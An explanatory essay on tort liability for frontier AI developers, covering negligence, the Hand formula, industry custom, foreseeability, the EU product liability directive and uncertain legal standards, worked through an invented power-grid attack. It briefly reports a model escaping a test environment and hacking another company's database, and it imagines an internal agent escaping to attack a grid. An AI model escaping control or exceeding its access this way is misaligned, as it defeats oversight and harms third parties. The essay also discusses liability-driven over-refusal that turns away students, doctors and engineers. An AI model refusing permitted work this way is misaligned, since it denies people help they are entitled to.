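# Does liability for speculative catastrophic harms make AI developers cautious or merely defensive?

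## What would count as caution, and what as mere defence?

Tort liability is the duty to pay for wrongfully harming someone, and victims enforce it by suing in a civil court. A driver who kills a pedestrian while looking at a phone may owe the family money, and a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg may owe the patient. In the United States, judges built most of this law case by case, and every state has its own version. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for legislators, lists three purposes: compensating people for wrongful injuries, deterring conduct that may cause them, and punishing those who inflict them.

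The argument about liability for AI is mostly about deterrence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), face little advance regulation in the United States. Tort law covers them by default, as it covers anyone whose activity puts other people at risk. The hope is that the threat of lawsuits will make these companies careful, but the worry is that it will mainly make them better at defending themselves in court. Caution is hardest to distinguish from legal defence when the disasters in question have never happened, because there is no accident record to show whether a company's efforts helped.

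### What a victim would have to prove

Suppose a company releases a model, and a stranger uses it to break into the control systems of a power grid. A region loses electricity for days, patients die in hospitals, and expensive equipment burns out. The patients' families and the equipment's owners sue the company.

Their most likely claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. They would have to prove duty, breach, harm and causation. Duty is the easiest to establish. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably endanger, whether or not they are customers. Breach means that the company fell short of that care, for instance by never checking whether the model could help with such an attack. Taking a risk is not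 enough to count as breach. The AI governance organisation Fathom gives the example of driving at night, which is risky but not negligent, whereas speeding at night down a winding residential road probably is. Courts weigh how likely the harm was, how bad it would be, and how burdensome the missing precaution was.

The harm must also be of a kind that courts recognise, such as death or property damage. Courts are much less willing to compensate purely economic losses, so a shop that lost a week's sales in the blackout might recover nothing, even if lost sales made up a large part of the region's losses.

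Causation is hard to prove in the grid case. The plaintiffs must show that the harm would not have occurred but for the company's breach, and that the link between the two is direct enough for the law to count (lawyers call this proximate cause). Victims of a cyberattack may never find out that the attacker used AI, let alone whose. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article that defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers, points out that the careless part of the company's conduct must have made the difference, so showing that the model helped is not enough. If the complaint is that the company skipped a test, the plaintiffs must show that the test would have led it to hold the model back or add a safeguard, and that this would have stopped the attack. But judges have often relaxed this burden where the carelessness was plain, so a developer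 could not count on it to avoid liability.

The attacker's own crime also complicates liability, because courts tend to let a defendant off when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. Companies that have publicly warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks would have difficulty arguing that they couldn't foresee one. But some courts have shielded gun makers from liability even for plainly foreseeable misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could split over AI in the same way.

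Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes the main category of strict liability as unusual activities that carry a high risk even when people conduct them with reasonable care. Storing explosives in a town is the standard example. Courts rarely add activities to this category, and they generally do not apply it to a manufacturer that no longer possesses the dangerous object.

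Products liability is a set of rules for sellers of products with defects in their design, manufacture or accompanying information. In principle the victim does not have to prove carelessness, though several of the tests are close to negligence in practice. Whether an AI model is a "product" remains unsettled. A federal trial court treated a chatbot as one in 2025, but no state court has clearly resolved the question for software in general. The rules also would not cover harm that arises without a sale, such as an attack with a stolen model. Ramakrishnan concludes that, for now, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

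A plaintiff who wins gets compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the loss, such as $3,000 for $3,000 of broken property, plus sums for pain and suffering where there was any. For especially bad conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's safety, a court may add punitive damages. These have an economic rationale as well as a moral one. Beider and Elliott (2003) give the example of a bolt manufacturer in *The Economics of U.S. Tort Liability*, a Congressional Budget Office primer. If investigators trace only one in five bolt-caused accidents back to the bolts, the manufacturer will take too little care unless it expects to pay five times the damage in those cases.

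### The deterrence sum

Some invented figures illustrate how liability should work. Suppose a developer's new model has a 1% chance of enabling a grid attack that does $10 billion of damage. If the developer must pay for all of it, its expected damages are $100 million. A $20 million monitoring system would halve the chance of an attack and cut its expected damages by $50 million, so the developer buys it. A second system, costing $60 million, would halve the remaining chance but cut expected damages by only $25 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. Society is also better off without the second system, since the money would do more good elsewhere.

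In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the economist Steven Shavell states the general version, in which *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* is the harm. The best level of care for society is the *x* that minimizes *x + p(x)h*. Strict liability makes the injurer pay for both the care and any harm, so the injurer chooses that *x*. Negligence leads to the same level of care if the court requires that *x*, because the injurer avoids liability by meeting the requirement.

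In the example, a developer that has bought the monitoring still creates $50 million of expected harm, which the developer pays for under strict liability but the public bears under negligence. In Shavell's model, injurers under negligence therefore do too much of the risky activity, even when they do it carefully. Ramakrishnan doubts that the two rules differ this much for AI, because a court can find it negligent to release a model at all if the remaining risk is unreasonably large.

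All of this depends on expected damages rising as much as expected harm does. Beider and Elliott say the incentive is right when a company expects to pay one dollar more for each additional dollar of injury. But a company can cut its expected damages without preventing any injury. Suppose $5 million of legal work, on disclaimers and the paper record, halves the developer's chance of losing the grid case. That saves it $50 million, as much as the monitoring saved, at a quarter of the price. With expected damages already down to $50 million, monitoring now saves the developer only $25 million. That still justifies the $20 million cost, but if monitoring cost $30 million, it would no longer be worth buying, although it would still spare the public $50 million of expected harm.

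### Speculative catastrophic harm

A speculative catastrophic harm is a very large harm that has not yet happened and whose probability experts dispute. "Speculative" describes the state of the evidence and does not mean fanciful. Ramakrishnan notes that the public record contains no successful act of biological terrorism with an AI model's help, and also that OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's online database. (Frontier-AI statutes in California and New York carry definitions of catastrophe of their own.)

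Three features make such a harm awkward for tort law, and each does separate damage to the deterrence sum.

Speculative catastrophic harms have a small probability of occurring. A chatbot that gives wrong medicine doses will harm people often enough for its developer to count the cases and learn from them, but a developer whose model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack on the power grid will most likely never be sued over one, whether or not it took care.

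The probability of catastrophe is disputed as well as small. Actuaries can price a rare event if they agree on how rare it is, but here even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A model that finds flaws in software helps the attacker and also the utility that wants to patch them, and which side gains more is an open empirical question. Liability works through the company's own estimate of the risk, so a company that sincerely puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million will spend almost nothing on preventing it. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of something like a winner's curse, in which the developers most eager to release are those that have most underestimated the risk.

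Finally, the harm may exceed any company's assets. A firm cannot pay out more than it has, so harm beyond the point of bankruptcy adds nothing to the threat of damages. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think full liability would be unfair or socially undesirable.

### Four responses to legal risk

A developer facing this sort of exposure can take real precautions, steps that lower the probability or size of the harm. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model with exceptional hacking abilities and gave certain parties, including organizations responsible for critical infrastructure, access before the wider public. If a utility can find and patch the holes in its systems before attackers get the same tool, an attack on the grid becomes less likely. Ramakrishnan rightly hedges the suggestion that the industry takes such risks seriously "perhaps partly because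 of its exposure to tort liability".

A developer can also spend heavily on things that add little safety. Courts treat a failure to follow industry custom as strong evidence of negligence, which gives a developer reason to run whatever tests its competitors run. Its engineers might know that these tests miss long, multi-step attacks of the kind that would bring down a grid. If the developer runs those tests anyway, at great expense, and only files the results for its lawyers, such an attack is just as likely to succeed.

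A developer can also limit its liability by withdrawing something useful, which need not be a whole model. Ramakrishnan thinks it plausible that consumer chatbots carry more legal exposure than equally profitable services for businesses, because some consumers are mentally ill, and so liability can push a developer out of the consumer market. Within a market, a developer afraid of paying for every overdose might train its model to "clam up" about safe doses of a common medicine. In the grid case, the model would refuse to look for flaws in control software even when the utility's own engineers ask. Beider and Elliott count such losses among the real drawbacks of tort law, along with drugs that never reach the market and swimming pools that towns close for fear of lawsuits.

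The last response is to avoid knowledge of the risk, or hide it. If a developer tests whether its model can attack a power grid and finds that it can, a plaintiff's lawyer may one day read the results to a jury to seek punitive damages, so it is cheaper not to run the test. Liability can have a similar effect on how a company releases its model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs of what users do with it. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download, victims will find it much harder to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan observes that the need to prove causation therefore rewards the riskier form of release, although under negligence the developer must also weigh the chance that a jury will find that choice unreasonable. This response is the worst of the four, since it can reduce a company's exposure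 to liability while increasing the danger.

### Harm avoided against cost

Many decisions fall under more than one of these headings. A model that declines a wide range of biology questions may stop the rare user who wants to make a pathogen, but it also turns away students, doctors and vaccine researchers. The refusals give the company a precaution to show a jury. A safeguard that a company installs purely out of fear of lawsuits can still prevent harm, so the company's motive does not settle whether the refusals are a good idea. That depends on how much expected harm they avoid compared with all the losses they cause society, including the help that legitimate users no longer get. A step that a company takes to lower its legal exposure is defensive if the losses it causes exceed the expected harm it avoids, or if it avoids none.

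A safeguard's design can greatly change the balance between the harm it prevents and the legitimate use it blocks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed questions on some dangerous topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them outright, so legitimate users could still get some help.

The test depends on the probability of harm, which is disputed. The $20 million monitoring system in the earlier example avoids $50 million of expected harm if the chance of an attack is 1%. If the chance is one in 10,000, it avoids only $500,000, and the same purchase looks merely defensive. So two people can agree on every other fact about a safeguard and still disagree about whether it is caution or defence.

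Injury statistics will not settle whether liability makes developers cautious or merely defensive. Beider and Elliott explain that the benefit of tort law is the injuries it prevents, which do not appear in records of trials and settlements. The best American study of punitive damages they could find compared the 46 states that allow such damages with the four that do not, and did not find fewer environmental or safety torts in the 46. With only four states in the second group, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Grid attacks are far too rare for even that sort of comparison.

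Better evidence would come from examining developers' safeguards and conduct directly. Outside testers could try to plan an attack with the safeguard on and then off, while someone else counts how often it blocks a utility's engineers. This would measure both sides of the test without requiring agreement on the chance of an attack. It would also help to know whether a company takes more care where the danger is greater or where lawsuits are more likely. Developers use their most powerful models inside their own firms, where serious risks can arise and outsiders see little. Heavy safeguards on the public chatbot alongside loose supervision of the internal agents would therefore suggest that a company is being defensive. Testing less or keeping fewer records after being sued would suggest the same, and the recent lawsuits over chatbots give researchers a first chance to check whether this happens.

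Even if a developer clearly improved after a lawsuit, the cause would be uncertain. Ramakrishnan cites research in which reputational damage from litigation deterred companies more than the money they stood to lose in court. A developer that adds a safeguard a month after being sued may be reacting to the publicity, and might have done the same after a critical newspaper story without a lawsuit.

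## How do courts judge care when experts disagree about the risk?

A court in a negligence case must decide whether the defendant took reasonable care. American lawyers often describe that decision with a formula from a case about a sunken barge. On 4 January 1944, men from a tug adjusted the ropes that held a row of barges to a pier in New York Harbor. The ropes failed and six barges drifted downriver. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

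In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the appeals judge Learned Hand considered whether the owner of a barge that broke away and sank had been careless to leave it unattended. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the loss if it did (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner is careless if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that storms and crowded harbors raise the danger, but that an attendant has to go ashore sometimes. This attendant had been away for 21 hours without an excuse, in a harbor busy with wartime traffic. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

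The $20 million monitoring system in the power-grid example halves the danger, so a court should weigh its cost against the expected harm it would avert. The two are equal when the chance of the $10 billion attack is 1 in 250. If the chance is 1 in 100, the system averts $50 million of expected harm, and a developer that skipped it was careless. If the chance is 1 in 1,000,000, the system averts only $5,000, and the formula does not require it.

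Suppose half the experts at the trial believe the first figure and half the second. Jurors might ask which camp is right. The plaintiffs have to persuade them that carelessness is more likely than not, so if the jurors can't decide between the camps, the developer wins. Jurors might instead ask what a reasonable company would do when the experts are split. A company that gave the two camps equal weight would put the chance of an attack at about 1 in 200. Monitoring would then avert about $25 million of expected harm, and skipping it would be careless. Monitoring would be worth buying even if the company gave the worried experts only 40% of the weight. The second approach seems closer to reasonable care, because a careful company would not act as if the reassuring experts were certain to be right.

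Real jurors do not have to assign a value to *P*. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. In federal courts, the judge first decides whether each expert's methods are reliable enough for the jury to hear the testimony. One expert might extrapolate from tests of the model's hacking skills and another from the lack of any such attack so far, and the judge could allow both to testify.

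Jurors also decide after the disaster has happened. An attack is 10,000 times as likely if the worried experts were right than if the other experts were, so a juror who began with an open mind would now be almost sure that the risk had been high. The developer did not have that evidence when it released the model, and courts are supposed to judge it by what was reasonable then, but jurors may find it hard to ignore the attack. Fathom sympathises with the juror who must judge which tests an AI company should have run ten years earlier, in a young and messy field. By the time of the verdict, the field may have changed so much that the case gives other companies little guidance on what to do now.

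Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *The case for AI liability* (2025) that liability can work while experts still disagree about a risk because it assigns responsibility after someone is hurt, whereas regulators need some agreement before they can write rules. This is a better argument for strict liability than for negligence, because under strict liability a court can order the company to pay without deciding what the risk had been. In a negligence case, the court still has to weigh the experts' disagreement to decide whether the company took enough care.

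### When a whole industry is careless

Jurors who can't settle on a probability can turn to the easier question of what other companies did. Falling short of industry custom counts heavily against a developer, but it is less clear whether following it offers any protection.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm off the Atlantic coast. The tugs had missed the weather forecasts because neither had a working radio. Most tugs had none, and only one towing line supplied them, but radios were cheap and reasonably reliable, and he thought that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a proposal for managing the risks of frontier AI, cites the case as precedent that custom does not override reasonable practice. Hand later cited an older example in *Carroll Towing*, an 1843 decision against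 the owners of a schooner that broke loose in Provincetown with nobody aboard, although leaving ships unattended was the custom in that harbor. But he also allowed that custom might settle whether a barge needed an attendant at night.

Courts have traditionally judged doctors differently, by the customs of their profession. A doctor who does what competent doctors customarily do has generally met the standard of care, and jurors are not supposed to decide for themselves whether the whole profession should have ordered another test. (Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena have studied what happened to patients when states changed whose customs set the standard.) Some scholars, including Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi, whom Ramakrishnan cites, want a similar professional standard for AI developers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that developers might also defend themselves by pointing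 to a future standard from NIST, the American standards agency, though it adds that an accepted practice would still have to survive logical scrutiny.

The tugboat case fits frontier developers better. Medical custom comes from many doctors who have treated similar patients and seen the results. The handful of AI companies have no comparable record for catastrophes, and they compete to release models quickly. Bad medical custom would also hurt doctors' own patients, whereas most victims of a blackout would never have dealt with the AI company. If five competing companies could set their own legal standard, they would all save money by setting it low.

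Courts also have little custom to defer to when the companies' practices differ. Suppose only two of the five run the $20 million monitoring system. Those two have shown that it works and what it costs, much as the one towing line with radios did. Jurors would still have to estimate *P*, but the other three could hardly claim that monitoring was impractical.

### What the developer could have known

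A company is negligent only if it could reasonably have foreseen the risk. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that this requirement will be a problem for victims of AI agents, which can act on their own in ways that are hard to foresee. It also warns against letting developers claim that they can predict a model's benefits but not its harms.

Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the defendant foresaw the details of the accident. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's suicide after he became dependent on a chatbot, and the court allowed a negligence claim to proceed. Fathom explains that the claim rested on the allegation that the developers knew of the risks before releasing the product.

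A developer may also be liable for a risk it didn't know about. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on responsibility for AI systems, reports that American courts have held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert, and that the leading summary of products liability law treats sellers as if they knew what reasonable testing would have revealed. In principle, a developer therefore gains no legal advantage by refusing to test whether its model can attack a power grid. But the plaintiffs would have to show what the missing test would have found, perhaps years later and without the original model.

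A related argument is the state-of-the-art defence, in which a manufacturer says that nobody could have known of the danger or prevented it with the knowledge and methods of the time. New Jersey's highest court took opposite approaches to it within two years. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers with asbestos diseases sued manufacturers under strict liability for failing to warn them. The court refused to let the manufacturers argue that the danger had been unknowable when they sold the asbestos. It reasoned that companies would do more safety research if they had to pay for dangers they failed to discover. It also thought that manufacturers could spread the cost among their customers, and that a trial about what scientists could have known decades earlier would be expensive and confusing.

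The other case, *Feldman v. Lederle* (1984), concerned an antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth. The court limited *Beshada* to its facts and held that a drug company generally must warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about when it sold the drug. But the court made the company prove that the knowledge had not been available, because the company was better placed to know.

Under *Beshada*, a disagreement among experts at the time of release would not help an AI developer. Under *Feldman* it might, but the developer would have to show that the danger had been unknowable, which is hard when experts were publicly arguing about it. The defence is more useful for a failure that nobody had imagined. When experts agree that a disaster is possible but disagree about its probability, the court returns to applying Hand's formula.

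Knowledge that emerges after release can also count. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that American manufacturers can have a duty to keep testing a product after they sell it and to warn of new dangers. So a developer cannot test its model once and ignore what users later discover.

### The European rule

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products* (2024), the new rules cover products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and they compensate only natural persons. Families of patients who died in a blackout could therefore sue under them, but the electricity company could not. The directive's preamble also treats a developer of AI systems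 as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU* news summary. Most American states have not yet settled whether such a developer counts as one.

The directive does not make liability depend on carelessness, but it keeps a version of the state-of-the-art defence, which European lawyers call the development-risks defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, the relevant time runs from the product's release until the product leaves the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of it, so the defence no longer covers a defect that researchers learn to detect a year after release. A developer that publishes the weights can argue more strongly that its control ended on the day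 of publication.

The test is what anyone could have discovered with the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what this manufacturer knew. In a 1997 case about the old directive, Giuseppe Tesauro, an adviser to the EU's highest court, argued that a single isolated scientific opinion about a product's danger could be enough to make the risk foreseeable, even if other experts disagreed. The court did not go quite so far, but it agreed that the most advanced knowledge counts if the manufacturer could have had access to it. On either view, a developer would struggle to use the defence for the general risk of AI-assisted hacking. It might do better if an attacker had got past its safeguards with a trick that no researcher had yet found.

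The answer may still depend on the country. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* dossier, and they may deny manufacturers the defence under certain conditions. Finland and Luxembourg denied it altogether under the 1985 law. Victims who claim negligence must rely on national rules, because the EU abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in early 2025.

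### Harm that no known precaution would prevent

The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* could have bought radios. AI developers may have no comparable precaution against some dangerous AI behaviour, because researchers do not yet know how to prevent it. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether negligence law can address such behaviour.

Weil starts with how courts handle car accidents. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. They do not ask whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians, or whether a lighter car would have been good enough. Economists call the decision to make a trip a choice of activity level, and the decision to drive slowly and sober a choice of care. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow about AI, asking whether a company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such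 a capable system at all, given how little anyone knew about making it safe.

Weil puts the point more strongly in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes. If a harm comes from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", he writes, a court cannot identify a reasonable precaution the developer should have taken, so the victim loses. Products liability would not help much. Weil explained on *Liability for AI Harms*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that a claim about a product's design usually depends on whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury. Sharkey notes that most courts do not insist on a specific alternative design, but they weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which again depends on the disputed probability.

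Weil's solution is strict liability. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues for the same rule by comparing advanced AI with dynamite blasting.

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil has misread negligence law, because courts can judge the decision to release a model whatever economists call it. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

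Ramakrishnan thinks courts don't question ordinary car trips because society accepts the risks of driving, whereas it has not accepted the release of AI systems whose dangerous behaviour nobody can predict. A developer that told a jury it had no way to reduce the danger but had released the model anyway would risk punitive damages. He found no AI developer that had tried this argument in court. OpenAI, for instance, answered a suit over a teenager's suicide by saying it had tested the model thoroughly and built in safeguards.

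Ramakrishnan is right that negligence law can apply to the decision to release a model, but it is unclear how often it would. A drug too harmful for anyone to use is an extreme case, very different from a general-purpose model that helps millions of people. Ramakrishnan wants to protect those benefits, and he suggests that judges should perhaps dismiss many claims about misuse before they reach a jury. That would also end some claims about careless releases. The suits he surveyed concern chatbots and their users, so they are little evidence of how companies would defend themselves after a catastrophe.

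Suppose the developer in the grid example had installed the monitoring, leaving a 0.5% chance of an attack and $50 million of expected harm, and the only other known safeguard would have cost more than it saved. Weil would expect the victims to lose under negligence, while Ramakrishnan would let them argue that the developer should not have released the model. But if delaying the release for a year would have cost the company and its users $1 billion, the victims would probably still lose, because releasing the model was reasonable even on the worried experts' figures. Under strict liability, they would win if they could prove the model had helped the attacker.

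The victims might succeed with a narrower complaint, that the developer should have given electricity companies the model a month before everyone else. If the delay would have cost $15 million and averted $25 million of expected harm by halving the remaining danger, the developer was careless not to do it. Weil could accept this result, since early access is a known precaution.

The larger the possible loss, the more the two views differ on expected harm. If an attack could do $1 trillion of damage, the worried experts' estimate would still put the monitored model's expected harm at $5 billion, and releasing it would be unreasonable even if waiting cost $1 billion. On the reassuring estimate, the expected harm would be only $500,000. Ramakrishnan's argument would let a jury judge the release decision, but the jury would then have to choose between the same experts.

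### Proving that carelessness made the difference

Weil also thinks many negligence claims will fail on causation, because nobody can trace a harmful output back through a model's billions of parameters to a test the developer didn't run.

The grid example has this problem even if everyone understands how the model works. The monitoring system would have stopped half of all attacks, so if the developer carelessly left it out and an attack followed, there is a 50% chance that monitoring would have stopped that attack. A civil plaintiff ordinarily has to prove that the developer's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm, and 50% falls just short. A developer could therefore skip a precaution that was clearly worth buying and still win every case. Strict liability avoids the problem because the victims need to prove only that the model contributed to the attack.

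Ramakrishnan replies that courts have long relaxed the ordinary rule when it would leave a class of deserving victims with nothing. If a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In a 1962 case, a captain did not turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The shipowner had to pay full damages, though nobody could show that a search would have found the sailor alive.

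On Calabresi's approach, the victims of the grid attack would probably reach a jury, because the monitoring was meant to stop AI-assisted attacks and one happened. But judges are most lenient toward plaintiffs when the carelessness is plain, as the captain's was, since everybody knows that a man in the sea may drown. When experts disagree about whether a precaution was worth taking, the carelessness is much less obvious, and judges have less reason to be lenient. So Ramakrishnan's answer is weakest for speculative catastrophic harms, though it may well be good enough when a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself.

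### When the model's behaviour is the evidence

Ramakrishnan wants courts to make carelessness itself easier to prove in some cases. Under his proposed "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a victim who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could go before a jury without further evidence that the developer was negligent. The jury could find for the victim but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

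The idea extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the passer-by need not explain what went wrong inside, because barrels seldom fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. To define a malfunction, Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could ask whether the behaviour would have been a crime or an intentional tort if a human had done it, whether it violated society's clear safety expectations, or whether it went against the developer's own intentions for the model.

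This would help victims find experts to testify for them in cases about disputed risks, which is difficult in practice. Much of the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies. Former employees of those companies founded many of the independent testing groups, and Ramakrishnan supposes that many still own shares in their old employers. The groups also need the companies' permission to test their models. Experts at these groups therefore have reasons not to testify against a developer.

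The doctrine would do little to help the victims in the original grid case, where a human attacker uses the model as a tool. If he splits the work into innocent-looking programming questions, the model may answer each one exactly as its developer intended. The victims could not point to a malfunction and would have to prove carelessness in the usual way. If a developer's internal agent escaped and attacked the grid by itself, the malfunction would be plain, and the victims' case would reach a jury. This difference fits the argument in *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) that different kinds of AI harm call for different liability rules.

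Weil's premise is a problem for the doctrine even in the case of the escaped agent. The falling barrel is evidence of carelessness because careful people can keep barrels from falling. If current science cannot prevent some kinds of AI behaviour, careful developers' models will sometimes misbehave too, so the misbehaviour is weaker evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan answers that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either omitted a precaution that would have revealed the risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. But the developer may also have run every known test and found nothing. Its lawyers would argue this, and under the weaker version of the doctrine, a jury that believed them could find the company not liable.

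## Does an uncertain legal standard produce too much care or too little?

A developer has to choose its safeguards years before a jury assesses them, and when experts dispute the risk, it can only guess how much the jury will demand. Some juries will demand too much and others too little, but Calfee and Craswell showed in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper of the US Federal Trade Commission, that these errors generally do not cancel out. Uncertainty lets a careless company escape liability some of the time, which weakens its reason to take care. But extra care also improves the company's chances in court, which can lead it to take more care than is worthwhile. Calfee and Craswell discussed the legal implications in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and published their model in an academic journal as *Deterrence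 and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

### Discerning and undiscerning courts

In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)H*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under negligence, the company pays for an accident only if a court finds it careless. If *q(x)* is the probability of that finding, given the company's care, the company minimizes *x + q(x)p(x)H*. Calfee and Craswell's example was a railway whose engines throw sparks into farmers' fields, but the same arithmetic applies to a frontier AI developer.

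Suppose a new model could cause an accident costing $1 billion. The chance of this accident is 8% if the developer spends nothing on care, 5% if it spends $10 million, 3.5% if it spends $20 million and 3% if it spends $30 million. Spending $20 million is best for society, since the next $10 million would prevent only $5 million of expected harm. A developer that knew the courts would require exactly $20 million of care would spend that much and never pay damages.

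Now suppose the developer doesn't know. Discerning courts can tell good safeguards from bad ones, though not perfectly. As the developer's spending rises from nothing to $30 million, the chance that they find it negligent falls from 100% to 90%, 50% and 10%. Undiscerning courts can barely tell the difference, so the chance falls only from 45% to 40%, 35% and 30%. The table adds the cost of care to the expected harm (for society) or to the expected damages (for the developer), with the lowest total in bold.

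| Care ($ millions) | Chance of accident | Cost to society | Developer's cost, discerning courts | Developer's cost, undiscerning courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 80 | 80 | 36 |
| 10 | 5% | 60 | 55 | **30** |
| 20 | 3.5% | **55** | 37.5 | 32.25 |
| 30 | 3% | 60 | **33** | 39 |

When courts are discerning, the developer spends $30 million, which is too much. The last $10 million cuts its expected damages by $14.5 million, but only $2.5 million of that comes from preventing accidents. The other $12 million comes from having a better defence if an accident happens anyway.

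If courts are poor at telling how careful a developer has been, the developer spends only $10 million on precautions. Spending another $10 million would prevent $15 million of expected harm but save the developer just $7.75 million, because it would usually have escaped liability anyway and the courts would barely notice the improvement.

A developer at the socially best level of care will want to take more care if *−q′(x)p(x)H > 1 − q(x)*, and less if the right-hand side is larger. At that level, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. The left-hand side is what the extra dollar of care saves the developer by making it more likely to win in court. The right-hand side is the part of the prevented expected harm that the developer would not have paid for, because it would have won.

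Jury errors about the standard of care can distort how careful companies are, even if juries are as likely to demand too much care as too little. Calfee and Craswell show that companies are likely to take too much care when a lot of expected harm remains after the best precautions, since they then have more to gain from winning in court. They are likely to take too little when good precautions would remove almost all the danger. In the 2024 AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil argued that juries can be inaccurate as long as they are not biased. He was discussing the size of damages. His argument holds there, because a company that cares about its average losses will respond to the average award, but it does not extend to the standard of care.

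Schwartz (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Legal Error*, says that too much care is the usual result unless juries' views vary greatly. For speculative catastrophic harms, they probably would. Suppose half of all juries would believe the reassuring experts and require nothing, while the other half would think the developer should not have released the model at all, as Ramakrishnan would allow. The developer then has a 50% chance of losing however much care it takes, so it spends $10 million, which is too little. But if $30 million of care would satisfy the worried juries, the developer would spend it and win every case. The result depends on whether any known precautions would satisfy people who take the danger seriously, and for some AI risks there may be none that would.

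Jurors may not weigh costs and benefits as the Hand formula prescribes. Jaeger (2021) found in experiments that lay people judge reasonableness more by how others behave than by costs and benefits. If real jurors are similar, a developer's chance of losing will drop sharply once the developer is as careful as its competitors, and further care will hardly reduce it.

### Documents instead of safeguards

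Suppose the developer can also spend $5 million on paperwork, such as policies, sign-offs and reports that its lawyers design for a future trial. The paperwork doesn't change the chance of an accident, but it halves the chance of losing in court. If courts are undiscerning, the developer now buys the paperwork and spends nothing on care, which costs it $23 million in total instead of $30 million. The chance of an accident rises from 5% to 8%, and the total cost to society rises from $60 million to $85 million.

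Paperwork makes safeguards a worse investment, as the legal work did in the power-grid example. The first $10 million spent on safeguards now reduces the developer's expected damages by $8 million instead of $16 million, so the developer no longer spends it.

A developer facing discerning courts would not buy the paperwork at this price. If the paperwork cost $4 million, the developer would buy it and cut its spending on care from $30 million to $20 million, the best level for society. The total cost to society would fall from $60 million to $59 million. Paperwork is harmful when courts can judge documents more easily than they can judge the risk.

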